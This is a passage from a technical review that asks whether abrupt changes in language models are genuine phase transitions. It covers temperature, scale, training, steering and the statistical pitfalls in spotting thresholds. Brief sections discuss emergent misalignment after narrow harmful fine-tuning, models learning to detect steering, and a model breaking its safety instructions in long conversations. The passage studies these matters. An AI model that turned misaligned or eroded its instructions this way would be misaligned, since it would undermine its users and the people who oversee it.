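### Rounding errors in stable and chaotic loops

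Chaotic loops are much more sensitive to rounding errors than stable, periodic ones. Graphics processors handle requests in batches, and changing the batch size can change the order in which they add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Jones ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. Within the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the text differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones.

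In a control with the same layout, repeated runs were identical to the last bit. The chaotic loops also separated about when their Lyapunov exponents predicted. The layout therefore introduced the differences, and the feedback either amplified or removed them.

In greedy decoding, rounding errors change the text when the top tokens have nearly equal scores, but in the chaotic loop they grow over many steps even without such a near-tie at the start. The contrast between chaotic and periodic loops depends on precise arithmetic. In the 16-bit format BF16, nearly all loops of both kinds separated within one or two steps.

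A chaotic loop can also look stable to a researcher who reads only the text. Along one line of settings with a different steering vector, Jones found 182 chaotic loops. In 65 of them, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 measured steps, although the underlying vector never settled into a cycle.

### How far this is from ordinary generation

Jones's loop feeds back an average of all tokens, which can change continuously, whereas ordinary generation feeds back one chosen token. The loop also keeps only its fixed prompt and the latest vector, while a normal context keeps growing. If the loop fed back only the most probable token, it would have a finite number of possible states, so it would eventually repeat itself and could not be chaotic in the strict sense.

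Random sampling also blurs the fine structure. Near the fold of the "is it" cycle, Jones replaced the exact average with an average over sampled tokens. The loop's average stay near the former cycle fell from 120 steps to 10.5 with 64 samples and 7.8 with 8. With a single sample, as in ordinary generation, such stays became rare.

Jones also looked for effects on ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which its soft-token loop was chaotic. The gap disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty. Slight steering that changed whether the loop was chaotic for a given prompt did not measurably change accuracy.

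The closest practical method is Soft Thinking, in which a model feeds back averaged embeddings as it reasons, while its context grows as usual. With this method, changing the batch layout changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school maths problems, compared with 2.3% under ordinary greedy decoding. But the rate was still 17.6% when Jones fed back only the most probable token in the same procedure, so averaging may not be the main cause. The model also solved only 22% to 30% of the problems with this procedure, compared with 89% under greedy decoding.

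## Do changes with temperature, model size or training behave like phase transitions?

A phase transition in the strict sense has to sharpen as a system grows, unlike the folds in Jones's loop. The evidence for one therefore depends on what researchers count as size and how many sizes they compare. Some researchers studying sampling temperature have compared texts of increasing length. Claims about model size and training often rest on three sizes or fewer.

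### Temperature and the length of a text

Small models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures and write nonsense at high ones. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models*, asked whether a phase transition separates these behaviors. They generated texts with GPT-2 small, replaced each word with a tag for its part of speech, and treated the number of tags as the size of the system. In a revised version, they repeated the analysis with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using 10,000 texts for each length and temperature.

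Their main measure is the integrated correlation

τ = N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²)

where N is the length of a text, m is the share of its tags that are proper nouns, and the angle brackets are averages over many texts. This is N times the variance of m. If distant words have little influence on each other, the variance shrinks as 1/N and τ levels off. If each text gets stuck repeating its own phrase, the share of proper nouns differs from text to text however long the texts are, and τ grows in proportion to N.

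τ kept growing with length, up to 1,024 tags, at temperatures below about 1, but levelled off at higher temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, in models of five other languages, and when they recorded only which characters were spaces. This difference in how τ changes with length is better evidence of a phase transition than a steep curve at a single length.

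But growth up to 1,024 tags doesn't show that τ would grow forever. In the earlier example of a model that writes each sentence in English or Chinese, a language lasts about 56 sentences at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a language lasts about 3,000 sentences, and halving it again gives about 9 million. A researcher who generated up to 1,000 sentences would see τ level off at a temperature of 1 and keep growing at 0.5. Yet the time a language lasts increases smoothly as the temperature falls, with no transition at any temperature above zero.

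The same reasoning applies to any model with a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. Sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can always break out of a repetition and fill the window with something else. Standard results on Markov chains then imply that correlations eventually fall off exponentially and that long-run averages are analytic in temperature. A strict phase transition would require the context window to grow with the text.

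Nakaishi and colleagues also conclude that natural language lies at the transition, partly because Pythia predicted human text best at a temperature near 1. But training minimises prediction error at a temperature of 1, so we would expect this result whether or not a transition occurs there.

### Peaks that a single word choice can produce

In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) look for transitions without first choosing an order parameter. They call any rapid change in the distribution of outputs a transition. They compare the outputs from a few settings just below each point with those from a few settings just above it, and look for peaks in the difference.

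They had Pythia 70M continue one prompt by ten tokens, 20,480 times at each temperature. The difference peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. They interpret these peaks as boundaries between frozen, coherent and disordered text, but say the upper one is better described as a crossover, because they saw a similar peak in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency, with no interaction between them.

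A choice between two tokens is enough to explain such a peak. Arnold and colleagues also measured a "heat capacity", which is how fast the average negative log-probability of the output (calculated at a temperature of 1) changes with temperature. If the model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by Δ, this is

C = (Δ/T)² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the likelier token. C has a single peak, at T ≈ 0.42Δ. A gap of 1.2 between the logits puts the peak at a temperature of 0.5, and a near-tie with a gap of 0.05 puts it at 0.02. The peaks they found may therefore reflect the logit gaps along one prompt's continuations. This would also fit their observation that the positions of the peaks depend strongly on the prompt. Because every output had ten tokens, the experiment cannot show whether either peak sharpens with length.

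The method also detects sharp changes with mundane causes. When the prompt was just a number, the outputs of all the Pythia models changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers in the range below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 as two.

### Power laws without a special temperature

Nakaishi and colleagues also found that at a temperature of 1, the correlation between proper nouns fell as a power of the distance between them. In physics, such correlations often appear at the critical point of a continuous transition. They also appear in human text, and some researchers have suggested that language models write natural text because they operate near a critical temperature.

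Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, tested this idea in an artificial language. One symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 tokens. The rules are known, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each next token instead of training a network to estimate it. They applied a sampling temperature to these probabilities, as is done with language models, and measured how much information the last token carried about earlier ones.

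This information fell roughly as a power of distance at every temperature tested. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, and they found no temperature at which the decay changed form. At high temperatures, though, the signal fell below the noise after a short distance, leaving as few as three distance levels to fit.

The tree explains why. In a simplified version with two symbols, the correlation between two tokens shrinks by a factor q for each branch on the path that connects them. Tokens that are r places apart in the text are about 2 log₂ r branches apart in the tree, so their correlation is

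q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ q)

Exponential decay along the branches becomes a power law along the text. The exponent varies smoothly with q, from −2 at q = 0.5 to −0.30 at q = 0.9. A power law alone is therefore not evidence of a critical temperature.

The formula is still consistent with the growth of τ. The sum of these correlations over all distances grows without limit if q is above about 0.71 and levels off if q is below it. In this tree, τ would therefore switch from levelling off to growing at that value of q, even though the correlations follow a power law on both sides. Whether the tree has a transition thus depends on which quantity a researcher examines.

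The artificial language did not show the pattern that Nakaishi and colleagues saw in GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.3, where correlations settled at a constant level over long distances. Hierarchical structure could explain the power laws, but the endless repetition needs another explanation. Kühn and Rosenow stress that their result does not rule out transitions in real language models.

### The dispute over random grammars

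Physicists have debated for several years whether an even simpler model of language has a phase transition. In the random language model, which Eric De Giuli proposed in 2019, a grammar's rules replace each hidden symbol with two others or with a visible word. The rules have random weights, and a temperature-like parameter ε controls how unequal the weights are. When ε is large, all rules are about equally likely and the text is close to random noise. When ε is small, a few rules dominate and the text has structure. Early simulations suggested a transition between the two.

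In *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021) argued that the change is only a crossover. They showed that the proposed order parameter depends on how often each hidden symbol occurs. If the tree grows forever, these frequencies are the leading eigenvector of a matrix determined by the rule weights. For any finite number of hidden symbols, the distribution of these frequencies is analytic in ε, even for infinitely long text. As the number of symbols increased from 2 to 10, the most pronounced feature in their results deepened but moved towards ε = 0.

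*Robustness of the Random Language Model* (2023) replied that the transition becomes sharp in an idealised limit. Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, worked out such a limit, in which the number of hidden symbols N goes to infinity and ε goes to zero while

x = ε ln N

stays fixed. They found three thresholds as x falls. At x = 1, symbols with the same parent begin to be correlated. At x = 1/2, some symbols become more common than others. At x = 1/8, the grammar freezes onto a small set of rules, and the entropy per symbol no longer grows with N. The last threshold comes from an approximation, which agreed with their simulations. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives similar thresholds for the weights of the rules that produce visible words.

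The two sides' results are compatible. At x = 1/8, ε is 0.034 for 40 hidden symbols, 0.018 for 1,000 and 0.009 for a million, so the threshold drifts towards zero, as Nakaishi and Hukushima found. The drift is very slow because halving ε requires squaring the number of symbols, so we can learn little about the limit from simulations at a few sizes.

Researchers still disagree about whether this limit is relevant to language. Nakaishi and Hukushima doubt it, because language is supposed to express infinitely many meanings with finitely many symbols. Giorlandino and colleagues reply, in effect, that adding hidden symbols is like adding grammatical features such as case, tense and gender.

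Toji and colleagues measured a scaling collapse for the random grammar they published in April 2026, in which neighbouring symbols influence each other. With exponents of 2.50 and 2.00, the curves for texts of 64 to 4,096 symbols fell on top of one another. The researchers chose the exponents by grid search, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting.

Toji and colleagues identify the change as a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, in which correlations follow a power law at every temperature below the transition, not only at the transition itself. Their simulations showed this pattern. The collapse is weaker evidence for a BKT transition, because its formula assumes that the range of correlations grows as a power law near the transition, while in standard BKT theory it grows exponentially.

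Some of their other results support the idea that the order comes from how the text grows. In a version with two kinds of symbol, the critical temperature fell from 0.34 to 0.20 when growth steps became ten times rarer, which gives the symbols more time to become disordered between steps. *Berezinskii--Kosterlitz--Thouless transition in a context-sensitive random language model* (2024) had reported a transition in a related grammar, but its symbols interacted over long distances, which can cause transitions even in simple chains of spins.

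These are all randomly generated grammars, not trained transformers, so they show only that a text-generating process can have a phase transition in a suitable limit.

### Model size

Testing finite-size scaling across models requires several sizes of otherwise similar models, but some papers that claim a transition propose a scaling rule without testing it. In *Latent Object Permanence*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) suggest that large models pass from a "liquid" to a "solid" phase about 42% of the way through their layers. They give a standard finite-size scaling formula, but they don't report exponents or show that data from different model sizes collapse onto one curve.

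Their order parameter measures how unevenly the numbers in an activation h of width d are distributed:

Ω = 1 − ‖h‖₁ / (√d ‖h‖₂)

Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h's entries and ‖h‖₂ is its ordinary length. Ω is 0 if all entries have the same size and close to 1 if one entry dominates. In a 30-billion-parameter model, Ω jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20. In an 11-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.63 to 0.81, and in the smallest models it stayed below 0.75.

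A single entry could cause such a jump. In a vector of 4,096 normally distributed numbers, Ω is about 0.20. Adding one entry large enough to make up 86% of the squared length raises Ω to 0.69, and at 99% Ω is 0.90. The jump therefore doesn't show that the representation as a whole has changed. Alpay and Kilictas also define the critical depth as the point where the average Ω changes most between neighbouring layers, so every model has one. Their five models come from different families, so differences in training and architecture could explain the contrast between large and small models.

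Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compares only two sizes, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The study follows the last layer's activations through more than 25,000 written chains of reasoning and counts the principal components needed to capture 95% of their variance:

| Subject | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

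Anderson describes the drop for law as a phase transition, in which legal reasoning "crystallises". But measurements from two models cannot show whether the number fell suddenly at some size or gradually over the whole range. The two models also come from different Llama releases. The value 501 appears three times in the table, so the measurement may have reached a ceiling. If so, the change in mathematics could be larger than it looks.

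Nakaishi and colleagues found that the change stayed near the same temperature in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that it isn't a quirk of one small model. This doesn't show that the change sharpens with model size, but their argument doesn't require that, because it uses text length as the measure of size. Janiak and colleagues did find sharper plateau boundaries in larger models, but they tested only two or three sizes per family, too few to establish a scaling law.

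### Sudden changes during training

In Hong and Hong's small Shakespeare model, several measures changed together without a phase transition. They trained the model with five random seeds and sampled 30,000 tokens at each checkpoint. In all five runs, the measures shifted around steps 230 to 250 of 600, while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

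Hong and Hong think the choice of measure is unlikely to have caused the shift, because several continuous statistics moved at once. But all of these statistics depend on exact-match scoring, which counts a word as correct only if every letter matches a word in Shakespeare's text. Even if accuracy per letter rose smoothly, longer correct words would appear late and then spread quickly, and every statistic that uses this scoring would change with them.

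They also interpret the temporary rise in misspellings as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier between two stable states, as in a first-order transition. A simpler explanation is that the model had started to write longer words. There are 26 possible strings of one letter, 676 of two and 17,576 of three, so a model learning to write three-letter words has many more ways to misspell them than it had with shorter words.

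When Arnold and colleagues applied their method to checkpoints of Pythia models, the output distribution for short prompts seemed to change sharply near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 training steps. Each apparent change came from a single unusual checkpoint, after which the outputs returned almost to what they had been. The changes were less prominent when the researchers compared six checkpoints on each side instead of one.

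Nakaishi and colleagues did use a measure of size in their work on training, where they repeated their text-length analysis at different checkpoints of Pythia 160M. The growth of τ with text length first appeared after about 100 training steps. Early on, the model's repetitions were as simple as "the the the". Complex repeated patterns, which produce many separate peaks in the frequency spectrum of the tags, appeared only after about 1,000 steps. The result shows when in training the temperature effect arises, but it doesn't show that training itself passes through a phase transition.

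Other researchers use "phase transition" for rapid changes inside the model. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox apply it to a stage of training when specialised attention heads emerge quickly. They suggest that this stage explains why models first get better at predicting how people read and then stop improving or get worse.

### A direction that turns during fine-tuning

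Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect with a very small change to the model, essentially a single learned direction added to the residual stream. This direction rotated sharply during a short period of training, and they link the rotation to a rapid change in behaviour.

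A steady process can make a direction turn quickly. Suppose the learned vector has one component of constant size and another, perpendicular to it, that doubles every ten steps. The direction hardly moves while one component is much larger than the other. But the vector turns from 10° to 80° away from the constant component in five doublings, or 50 steps, even though the second component may have been growing at the same rate for hundreds of steps before. Plotting the two components separately would show whether something new began when the direction turned.

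Arnold and Lörch studied the same kind of fine-tuning in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). They described order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and had a language model score the answers. They estimated how much of the total change in the outputs each description captured. Behaviour changed later than the peak in gradient size would suggest, so a sudden event in the training statistics doesn't necessarily mark when behaviour changes. Their order parameters help describe what changed, but they don't show whether the change would sharpen in a larger system.

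### Hidden progress before a jump

A model can improve internally for a long time before its answers get better. The best-known example is grokking. As Hong and Hong recount, Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks soon memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

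In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solved such a task, which let them measure the general solution separately from the memorised answers. The general solution developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. That accuracy jumped later, as the network removed what it had memorised.

A simple calculation shows how steady progress can stay hidden. Suppose the general solution gives the right answer a score g, while 100 wrong answers have random scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model picks the answer with the highest score:

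| g | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 99.7% |

Even if g rises linearly, by 1 every thousand steps, accuracy stays near zero for more than a thousand steps and then climbs from 10% to 87% in the next thousand.

Gradual progress inside one network doesn't rule out a transition in the limit of large networks. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel analysed grokking in a simplified two-layer network and found two competing solutions, one that memorises and one that generalises, which exchange stability as in a first-order transition. A theory of this kind can predict how the change sharpens with network size, which can't be determined from a single accuracy curve.

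### Different runs, different outcomes

Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that differences between random seeds explain some apparent jumps in capability as models grow. On the tasks they studied, runs fell into two groups, successes and failures. The share of successes changed continuously with model size, but looking at only one run per size could make the change seem sudden.

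Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily from 18% to 82%. A researcher who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 10% and 90%. In 57% of such experiments, both scores appear and every failure comes at a smaller size than every success, which looks like a jump at one critical size. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would often move the jump to another size. The median over many runs would also jump, because it switches from 10% to 90% when the chance of success passes one half.

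Averages over seeds can also hide abrupt changes, as averages over prompts do, if each run improves at a different training step.

The split into two groups may point to a first-order transition, near which one would expect two distinct outcomes at the same setting. If so, the range of sizes over which both outcomes occur should narrow as some other measure of size, such as the amount of training data, increases. If the range stays equally wide, the runs have two possible outcomes, but the change from one to the other isn't becoming sharper.

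## How do analysts find thresholds that are not there?

Every set of measurements has a steepest point and a best place to split it in two, even if it is pure noise. A researcher who picks either point from the data, then tests it as if they had chosen it in advance, will report too many thresholds. Sampling error, the spacing of the measurements and the way a researcher averages over prompts can create more false thresholds.

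### A breakpoint chosen from the data

Suppose a researcher measures a response at 50 steering strengths to see whether its average changes at some strength. If a theory predicts a change at a strength of 2, the researcher can compare the measurements below 2 with those above it. The usual test statistic is the square of the difference between the two averages, divided by the variance of that difference. If nothing changes at 2, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases.

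Researchers usually have no theory that predicts where a threshold should be, so they test every possible split of the data and keep the one with the largest test statistic. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Neighbouring splits divide the data in almost the same way, so the tests are far from independent, and the right critical value is harder to find.

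Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, explain how the statistician R. B. Davies approached the problem. The location of a change exists only if there is a change, so the standard theory of test statistics does not apply. Davies treated the statistic as a curve q over all possible locations. The highest point of this curve can lie above a level c in only two ways. Either q is already above c at the lower end of the range, or it crosses c from below somewhere inside the range. Therefore

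P(max q > c) ≤ P(q > c at the lower end) + expected number of upward crossings of c

Gross and Vitells applied Davies's result to particle physics, where researchers look for a bump in the data at an unknown mass. They counted crossings of a low level in 100 simulations without a bump, then used the result to extrapolate to higher levels. In their example, a bump of a size that would appear by chance 0.27% of the time at a mass chosen in advance would appear somewhere in the range of masses searched about 6% of the time.

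Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a relationship changed at an unknown date. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived how the largest statistic behaves when nothing changes. The critical value depends on how much of the range the researcher searches. For one parameter at the 5% level, the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published gives:

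| Part of the range searched | Critical value |
|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

The first value should equal the usual 3.84 but differs slightly because Andrews estimated the table's values by simulation. A researcher who searches the middle 70% of the range but keeps 3.84 as the critical value will find a break in roughly 40% of large data sets that contain none.

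Andrews's values can also mislead when the noise varies along the range, according to *Testing Parameter Stability*. The noise usually does vary in steering experiments. With 20 completions at each strength, the standard error of the measured share is 11 percentage points when the true share is 50% and 5 points when it is 5%. A safer method is to simulate many data sets from a smooth curve with the same number of completions, run the complete search on each one, and count how often the largest statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, describe this as the standard remedy in physics. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires.

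### The rival has to be a curve

Even with a correct critical value, a significant result rejects only the hypothesis that nothing changes. Andrews showed that the tests can detect any kind of change in the parameters, including a gradual one, so a significant result doesn't mean that the change happened at a single point.

Segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, has the same weakness. Suppose the true response is s² for intervention strengths s from 0 to 1, a smooth curve with no threshold. The best single straight line has an average squared error of 1/180. Two lines that meet at s = 0.5 reduce the error to 1/2,880, one-sixteenth as large. With little noise, a researcher who compares only these two models will almost certainly conclude that there is a threshold at 0.5.

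If the researcher had tested strengths from 0 to 2, the best breakpoint would have been at 1. A real threshold would not move when the range of the experiment changes, so refitting the breakpoint model on part of the range is an easy check.

A smooth curve of similar flexibility is a better comparison for two connected lines. The lines have four adjustable numbers (two slopes, the position of the breakpoint and the height there), and so does a logistic curve with adjustable upper and lower limits. The researcher can fit both to the results at some intervention strengths and see which better predicts the results at the others.

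*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses breakpoints more cautiously. It removes a straight-line trend from two measures of how a group of agents uses language, then applies an algorithm that divides each series into intervals, with a penalty for each extra boundary. Removing a straight line leaves any curvature, so the algorithm might still split a smooth curve. But the paper treats the boundaries only as candidates, checks whether they persist when the penalty varies, and would call one a transition only if a separate measure also changed.

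### Too few completions

At a true rate of 50%, two neighbouring steering strengths with 20 completions each will differ by 30 percentage points or more about 8% of the time. An experiment with eleven strengths has ten such pairs, so even if steering has no effect, a gap this large between some pair of neighbours is about as likely as not. The researcher would need 625 completions at each strength to reduce the standard error of each measured rate from 0.11 to 0.02.

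Those completions also have to be independent. In the steering experiments described earlier, Taimeskhanov and colleagues collected 384 completions at each strength, 32 for each of 12 prompts. If all 384 were independent, the standard error at a rate of 50% would be 0.026. If instead half of the prompts always produced the concept and the other half never did, each prompt's 32 completions would count as only one independent result, and the standard error for prompts in general would be 0.14. Counting repeated samples as separate evidence is called pseudo-replication. A simple way to avoid it is to resample whole prompts, not single completions, when estimating the error.

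This matters most for claims about new prompts, because much of the difference between prompts cancels out when a researcher compares two intervention strengths on the same 12 prompts.

### Too few strengths

*Steering Awareness* (2025) studies whether models can learn to detect that someone is steering them. The detection rate was 0% at steering strength 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, which the paper describes as threshold behaviour. A sudden jump between 0.5 and 1 would give these results, but so would a steady rise over that range of about 11 percentage points per 0.1 of strength. The paper's own theory treats detection as picking out a signal from normally distributed noise, and in such a model the detection rate rises smoothly with signal strength.

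A coarse grid can also hide what happens on either side of a zero crossing. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) steers code-writing models from Python towards other languages, at strengths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Its score is negative when the model favours Python keywords and positive when it favours the target language's. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Rust, the score went from −0.917 at a strength of 1 to +0.001 at 2, and rounded to 0.000 at 4 and 8. Although the sign changed, the model had stopped favouring Python without starting to favour Rust. The paper warns against treating such crossings as switches, because several happened at strengths where the generated code had already degraded.

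A finer grid has limits too. The 50 blends that Janiak and colleagues tested between two prompts are 1/49 apart. If the output covers its whole range between two neighbouring blends, the measured slope is 49, whether the true slope is 60 or 6,000. The measured slope also depends on where the grid points fall. For a straight rise exactly 1/49 wide, it is 49 if the rise runs from one grid point to the next, and half that if a grid point falls in the middle of the rise. As slopes approach this limit, analysts can no longer tell from the measured slopes which of two models has the sharper boundary.

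Noise has the opposite effect and makes the steepest slope look too steep. Suppose the true response is a straight line from 0 to 1, and each of 50 evenly spaced measurements has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The true slope is 1 everywhere, but the largest of the 49 slopes between neighboring measurements will average about 4. With 100 measurements it will average about 8, because the same errors are divided by smaller steps. A researcher who refines the grid could mistake this noise for a boundary that gets sharper at finer resolution. The problem affects sampled completions more than the curves from Janiak and colleagues, which contain no sampling noise.

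### What averaging does to a jump

The mean over prompts that each jump at a different strength is smooth, so it hides the jumps. Their median still jumps, as if they all jumped at the same strength. If 1,000 prompts jump from 0 to 1 at strengths spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the median is 0 up to a strength of 0.5, where half of them have jumped, and 1 after that.

The median is the better guide to steepness if the prompts' curves differ only in position. If they all have the same rising shape f, and c is the position of each curve, then the median curve is

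f(s − median of c)

which is exactly as steep as the individual curves. Janiak and colleagues note that their median curves could have become sharper during training because the jumps moved closer together, without any change in the boundaries themselves. By this formula, that could happen only if the curves also differed in shape.

Taking the median of yes/no labels can also produce a jump when the underlying change is gradual, as in the earlier example of training runs that either succeed or fail.

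### Do neurons step or ramp?

Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether a smooth average hides sudden jumps. In a common experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and decides which way they are going. On average, neurons in a brain region called the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing rate before the choice. Many researchers take this ramp as a sign that the neurons add up evidence over time.

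In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out that sudden steps at different times on different trials would give the same average as gradual ramps. They fitted a stepping model and a ramping model to the individual trials of 40 neurons. The stepping model did better for 31 of them.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its step at any time in the trial, while the ramp had to start at a fixed time. Latimer and colleagues, in their *Response to Comment*, answered that the critics were mostly disputing extrapolations the original report had not made.

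In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) simulated neurons that ramp and analysed them with the original code, which correctly favoured ramping in all but one of the simulated data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated firing rates, the same code strongly favoured stepping. In the ramping model, a falling firing rate can only keep falling towards zero, but real neurons often level off at about 10 spikes per second. The stepping model allows rates to settle at any level. The ramping model therefore fitted worse because of its lower limit, not because the rates changed suddenly.

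Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and a more flexible shape. The ramping model then explained about as many neurons as the stepping model, but for many neurons the fitted ramps fluctuated so much that the two models became hard to distinguish. Both models may also be incomplete. Zhao and Kording (2018), in *Rate fluctuations not steps dominate LIP activity during decision-making*, warn that comparing two models is hard to interpret if neither includes an important source of variation.

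Steinemann, Stine and colleagues later observed single decisions more directly in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2023), by recording up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combining their activity into one signal. On single trials, this signal wandered up and down as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence would, instead of jumping. This is strong evidence that the population as a whole ramps, but single neurons could still step at different times within the same trial, a possibility that Latimer and colleagues raised in 2015.

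The same difficulty has come up in studies of other brain signals. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a ramp was the best fit for about half of single trials, and a step was the best fit for about half. The paper relies on other evidence to argue for ramps.

Neuroscientists need a statistical model to infer a neuron's firing rate from a handful of random spikes. Language model researchers can measure log-odds and activations with almost no noise, and can do so for one prompt at as many intervention strengths as they like. Plotting each prompt separately then shows whether it changes in a step or gradually, which averaging can hide. Researchers who measure sampled text instead also need a statistical model, because each completion is a single noisy outcome.

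### Choosing what to report

A researcher who looks for a threshold in 24 layers along four steering directions has 96 response curves. If each curve has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will seem to have a threshold even if none does. If the researcher reports only the clearest one, the evidence for a threshold will look much stronger than it is. The same problem arises if the researcher chooses the prompts, or switches from log-odds to token ranks, after seeing which choice gives the sharpest curve.

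Grosso and colleagues note that it is not obvious how far to correct for searching in many places. A student may count only the places searched in one analysis, while the head of a large experiment may count every analysis by every member. They recommend that researchers say which definition they used, since a result that is notable under the narrower count can be unremarkable under the broader one. In a steering experiment, the researcher would list every layer, direction, prompt set and measure they tried. Researchers can also make these choices using half of the prompts, then test for a threshold on the other half. Janiak and colleagues did something similar when they followed six hand-written pairs of prompts with 1,000 randomly drawn pairs.

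Controls help only if they test the claim in question. *CBMAS* (2026) looks for "tipping points" in steering and finds a possible one near α = 0, where supportive words overtake others in the model's ranking. As a check, it shows that the logit difference rises continuously with α for this direction and stays flat for random ones. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but a continuous rise is no reason to think that anything special happens at α = 0.

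*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives, because many methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a brain scan seemed to show that a dead salmon was responding to pictures of people. Activation plateaus pass a test against random weights, because Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in untrained models.

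### Were 20 of 21 failures really sudden?

In an exploratory forum post, a student describes 26 long conversations with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 14 of them the model had instructions never to use contractions such as "don't", and in the other 12 it had safety instructions. It eventually broke its instructions in 21 conversations. The student classifies 20 of these failures as sharp transitions and one as gradual, with turn 10 as the most common breakpoint, and interprets this as a bifurcation.

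The post gives no rule for telling sharp failures from gradual ones, and both obvious ways to locate a breakpoint would favour sharp ones. One is to look for the first violation in the text. Suppose the model has a constant 10% chance of using a contraction in each turn. It will follow the instruction for a while and then suddenly break it, on average at turn 10, although nothing about the model has changed. After a real switch, contractions should be much more common than before the first one. Even that increase could come from the text alone, since the model's input now includes a contraction from its earlier answer.

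The other way is to look at the activations, but the student recorded them only every five turns, from turn 5 to turn 30. A gradual change that took four turns could fall entirely between two recordings and look like a jump.

The post also reports that two of the model's 80 layers predict with 85.7% accuracy whether a conversation will end in failure. All 12 safety conversations failed, so only the 14 about contractions can test the prediction. An accuracy of 85.7% is 12 out of 14, and always predicting failure would get 9 right. Coin flips would get at least 12 right only 0.65% of the time, but the 80 layers form 3,160 pairs, so about 20 pairs would be expected to do that well by chance.

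The student says that the sample is small and that the conclusions are hypotheses to test. The student also reports that the activations did not become more variable before a failure, which is evidence against the post's interpretation because variability often rises before a bifurcation.

### How often do pooled experiments reveal thresholds?

Ecologists have looked for thresholds on a much larger scale. Many environmental policies assume that ecosystems change abruptly once a pressure such as warming or fishing passes a certain level. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand et al., 2020) tested this assumption with 4,601 measured effects from 36 meta-analyses, each combining many studies of one kind of pressure.

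In 23 of the 36, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. If ecosystems cross thresholds, the responses should also become more varied, because some systems will have crossed one and others will not. The spread changed significantly in only eight cases. In three of these it grew only at the most extreme pressures, and in two it shrank, which left three cases consistent with a threshold. None of the 36 showed responses that fell into two separate groups.

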